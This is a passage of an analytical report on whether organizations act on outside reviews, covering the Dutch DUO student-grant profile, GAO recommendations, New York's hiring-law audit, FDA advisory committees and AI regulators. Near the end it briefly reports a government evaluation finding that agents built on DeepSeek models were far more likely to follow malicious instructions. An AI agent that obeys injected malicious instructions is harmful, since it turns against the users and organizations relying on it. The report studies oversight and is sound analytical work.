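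The strongest evidence that the assessments were inadequate is the FTC's 2019 order against Facebook, which came with a $5 billion penalty. The order requires future assessors to gather and test their own evidence rather than rely primarily on statements by Facebook's management, and it allows the FTC to remove an assessor. These changes resemble the audit reforms in Gujarat, but Facebook still pays its assessor, so part of the old incentive remains.

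### The Dutch student grants

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, responded very differently to outside reviews. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to help choose whose address to check. The profile scored students on their age, type of education, and how close they lived to their parents. Inspectors visited many high scorers, and students DUO judged to be cheating had to repay money and often pay a fine.

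In June 2023, Dutch journalists reported that nearly all the students who went to lawyers over these accusations had a migration background. DUO stopped using the profile, and the education ministry had outsiders examine it. PwC reviewed the whole process of checking students, and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, studied the profile.

PwC found that the checks had fallen disproportionately on students with a migration background. When the government published the findings on March 1, 2024, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologized for indirect discrimination. In May, Algorithm Audit confirmed the pattern with data from the national statistics office. In November, the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

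DUO's failure before 2023 was due more to inability than to unwillingness. The profile didn't use ethnicity, and DUO held no records of students' backgrounds, so its ordinary data couldn't reveal the disparity. Algorithm Audit's follow-up study is the best evidence for this, because it needed the statistics office's data to measure the bias directly. But this only partly excuses DUO, which could have requested such a study years earlier and had never properly justified the criteria it used. Flagging students for living near their parents should have raised questions about communities where that is common.

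PwC firms worked on the Australian, American and Dutch cases, so the choice of assessor explains little about what happened to the findings, although the comparison is loose because PwC is a network of separate national firms. The client's situation mattered more. Journalists had already exposed the Dutch problem, so shelving the report would not have hidden it. DUO had also stopped using the profile, and the ministry could accept the criticism without giving up a program or a promised saving. In Australia, the department still hoped to recover large sums through Robodebt, and to accept the findings, its senior officials would have had to admit that their own scheme was failing.

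Dijkgraaf took office in 2022, long after DUO introduced the profile, so he was apologizing mostly for other people's decisions. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, so ministers knew how much damage a long denial could do. Repayment also cost little compared with Robodebt's A$2.4 billion.

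Any of these differences could explain the Dutch response, and one case isn't enough to tell which mattered. The case suggests that organizations are more likely to act on an outside review when they can't keep the result secret and have already stopped the practice. But those conditions arose only because journalists had found the problem, 11 years after DUO began using the profile. The reviews helped students get their money back but came too late to prevent the false accusations.

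## Regulators and public agencies as recipients of outside findings

Official inquiries examined Robodebt and the Post Office because something had gone badly wrong. Most outside reports to public bodies attract much less attention, but government auditors routinely record what happens to them.

### How the GAO follows up

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It can't order agencies to act, but it checks on its recommendations at least once a year, posts their status in a public database, and writes to agency heads about the ones it considers most important. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025 reports 31 such letters. That year, GAO also wrote to some agencies' chief financial officers and chief information officers for the first time. GAO staff must document that their work caused a benefit before GAO claims credit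 for it, which is more than most AI developers do when they credit an outside tester.

Until 2024, GAO published the share of its recommendations that agencies had implemented after four years. The share was between 75 and 77 percent from 2020 to 2023, then fell to 70 percent in 2024. GAO now allows five years, because the problems it studies have become more complex and often involve several agencies. The five-year rate for 2025 was 77 percent, below the target of 80 percent.

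The 70 and 77 percent implementation rates should both cover the recommendations GAO made in fiscal 2020, the first after four years and the second after five. The increase therefore doesn't mean that agencies became more responsive. GAO's summary table has no four-year figure for 2025, so it doesn't show whether the decline continued.

Some agencies take much longer than five years. In 2016 GAO recommended minimum opening hours for the call centers that help people with student loans, and the Education Department introduced them in October 2024. The rate also counts every recommendation equally. One led the disaster agency FEMA to add instructions on reporting fraud to a guide for grant recipients. Another led the Small Business Administration (SBA) to tighten its checks on pandemic loans, which GAO estimates saved $16.6 billion.

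### GAO's advice on AI

In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, its largest set on AI. They won't enter the five-year measure until fiscal 2029, so we can't yet fairly compare a rate for AI with the 77 percent.

The individual entries show slow progress. GAO recommended that the White House budget office, OMB, issue the guidance on AI that federal law requires, including advice on preventing discrimination. OMB agreed, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in an entry last updated in May 2024. According to GAO testimony, the Department of Veterans Affairs had not acted on a recommendation to update its inventory of AI systems or on 26 others about managing its information technology. In 2026 GAO recommended that four agencies collect lessons from their purchases of AI, and all four agreed. The recommendation to the Defense Department is still open, which is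 normal for one so recent.

Changes in policy may explain some of the delay. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 placed over 100 requirements on agencies. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and OMB then issued two new memoranda on AI, according to GAO. An agency partway through complying with the old rules had good reason to wait for the new ones.

Lack of expertise is a weaker excuse when the law requires an agency to act. The Small Business Administration (SBA) published none of the AI inventories required of it from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses of AI, all in early development. Compiling such a short list shouldn't take much expertise, so the agency probably didn't treat the requirement as urgent.

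NASA's record also suggests that technical expertise isn't enough. GAO told NASA that the agency had implemented 72 percent of five-year-old recommendations, five points below the government-wide rate, and no priority recommendations since August 2025 (NASA Watch quotes the letter). The five-point gap could be chance. GAO's advice to NASA is also often about controlling the cost and schedule of large projects, and engineering skill may not help much with that.

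### The audit of New York's hiring law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish bias audits of their hiring software. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, called this enforcement "ineffective".

The department had found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. DCI Consulting reports that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies published the results. Since the Comptroller described them only as potential violations, the department may have had an innocent explanation for some, but it is unlikely to have had one for nearly all of them.

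The commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's technology office had advised the department on its rules for the law, but the department didn't consult that office when judging whether companies were complying. According to DLA Piper, the department also didn't use its own enforcement workbook.

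A lack of expertise explains why staff missed faults in the audits, but not why they didn't use the workbook. They may not have realized that the reviews were difficult, as Cohen and Levinthal's account of lockout would suggest, or nobody may have thought the reviews were important enough to do properly.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations but received only two in the period the Comptroller examined, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

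Bad routing can't be the main reason there were so few complaints, though. Even if the hotline had also lost 75 percent of real complaints, the two received would mean that people tried to file only about eight. More likely, applicants don't complain about the software because they don't know an employer is using it. The student investigators in *Null Compliance* found very few notices to candidates.

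### How the city answered

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The department agreed to adopt ten fully and one partly. If it does, it will have acted on 85 percent of them.

| The department agreed to | The department declined to |
|---|---|
| Explain how to file a complaint, train staff and track each case | Study why it receives so few complaints |
| Consult the technology office and review bias audits more thoroughly | Set up ways to find violations that nobody has complained about |
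| Check whether employers renew their audits every year | Fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller found, though it may review some |
| Interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools | |

The department defended its reliance on complaints by citing limited resources and saying it had no evidence of widespread violations. The first reason is plausible. The second is much weaker, because the department refused the recommendations that would have brought in many more cases and helped it find out whether violations were widespread. It mostly accepted advice on handling the cases that already reach it.

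An agency's first response to a recommendation doesn't always predict whether it will act on it. The New York City Comptroller, a separate office, followed up on an earlier audit of the city's Equal Employment Practices Commission and found that the commission had implemented all three recommendations, even though it had disagreed with two and hadn't responded to the third. The commission's legal duty to audit other city agencies may have mattered more than whether it agreed with the auditors.

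### What has changed in New York since the audit

The department's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In May 2026, he testified that the department had 409 employees and authorization for 561, the most in its history, and would receive money for 181 new posts by fiscal 2029 (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). According to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, the department also has a new Research and Analytics Division, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities.

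The audit probably explains little of this growth. A month before the Comptroller published the audit, New Yorkers elected a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who chose Levine and expanded the budget. Levine's testimony lists cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, a storage company and a car dealer, but none under Local Law 144. He planned to use the first new posts to implement major new laws. Cases against employers may still follow, because in October he presented an AI strategy that emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

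New York City has been slow to act on an earlier state audit of how its agencies use AI. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had only partly implemented the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations by April 2026. It had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks, but it still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for complaints from the public. The City Council has since required a new office to handle such complaints. The office was due by June 2026, but by August the city had announced little beyond six budgeted posts.

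### The FDA and its advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has far more expertise in its field than New York's department has in AI. It still asks committees of outside experts for non-binding votes on some difficult decisions about medicines.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) compared FDA advisory committee votes from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's decisions. The FDA approved the drug after 97 percent of favorable votes but withheld approval after only 67 percent of unfavorable ones. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), who studied 2008 to 2015, found that the FDA disagreed with its committees 22 percent of the time and was more cautious than they were in most of those cases. The results may differ because a company can return with more data after a rejection, so the count depends on whether a study uses the FDA's first decision or its eventual one.

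Both studies found that the FDA usually agrees with its committees. This fits the theory that experts make good use of outside advice, but it doesn't show that the advice influenced the FDA, because the agency's staff and the committee look at the same trials and would often reach the same conclusion separately.

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is a clearer test, because the FDA's leaders and the committee disagreed. In November 2020, none of the 11 committee members voted that the main trial was good evidence that the drug worked. The agency's own statisticians had also doubted the evidence. The FDA approved the drug the following June on the separate ground that it reduced a protein in the brain, and three committee members resigned. The FDA had the expertise to understand the committee's objection, and also to build a legal and scientific case for approving the drug anyway.

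### What AI regulators have done with evaluations

Government bodies that evaluate AI models differ greatly in staff and power. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, and CAISI is smaller. Both depend on voluntary agreements with developers and can't restrict a model.

The European Commission's AI Office has much more power. It had more than 125 employees in 2025, though these included lawyers, economists and administrators. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate the most capable models, appoint independent experts to help, restrict a model's sale and fine its developer. A panel of outside scientists can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission may use its powers in response, but doesn't have to. Four months is too short to judge how it will treat such evidence.

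The American export controls on Claude Fable 5, which followed Amazon's report, are the clearest case of a government acting on an outside finding. Anthropic says CAISI later judged even the original safeguards to be strong. If so, the government either restricted the model before its own experts had finished assessing it or gave their view little weight.

Purchasing decisions can also come before the evaluation that supports them. NASA and the US Navy told staff not to use the Chinese model DeepSeek in January 2025, and parts of the Commerce Department did the same by March. CAISI, part of that department, published its evaluation at the end of September and found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. The finding supports the bans but came too late to have caused them, and the agencies had been worried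 mainly about where their data would go.

### Expertise, legal power or political priority

A public body's legal power limits what it can do but does little to explain when it acts. New York's department found one problem during a period when it could fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day. Congress has more power than any agency, yet 277 of GAO's recommendations to it were open in February 2026, and recent bills would have at least partly addressed only 103 of them, according to GAO's *Recommendations for Congress*.

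An agency's expertise seems to affect how well it judges the evidence more than whether it acts. New York's reviewers missed faults that better-prepared auditors found in the same documents. The US government acted quickly on Amazon's report but may have overestimated the danger.

Political priority best explains when governments acted in these cases, although the evidence is thin. The reasoning also becomes circular if researchers conclude that an issue was a priority because the government acted on it. They can avoid this by measuring priority beforehand, for instance from budgets and leaders' instructions to their staff.

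New York could soon provide a test of whether low priority or lack of expertise has limited enforcement of Local Law 144. The department has the same powers under the law as before, but its leadership and budget have changed. If it starts bringing cases against employers before it hires AI specialists, low priority was probably the main obstacle. If it reviews many more bias audits and still misses the faults that the Comptroller's staff can find, it lacks expertise.
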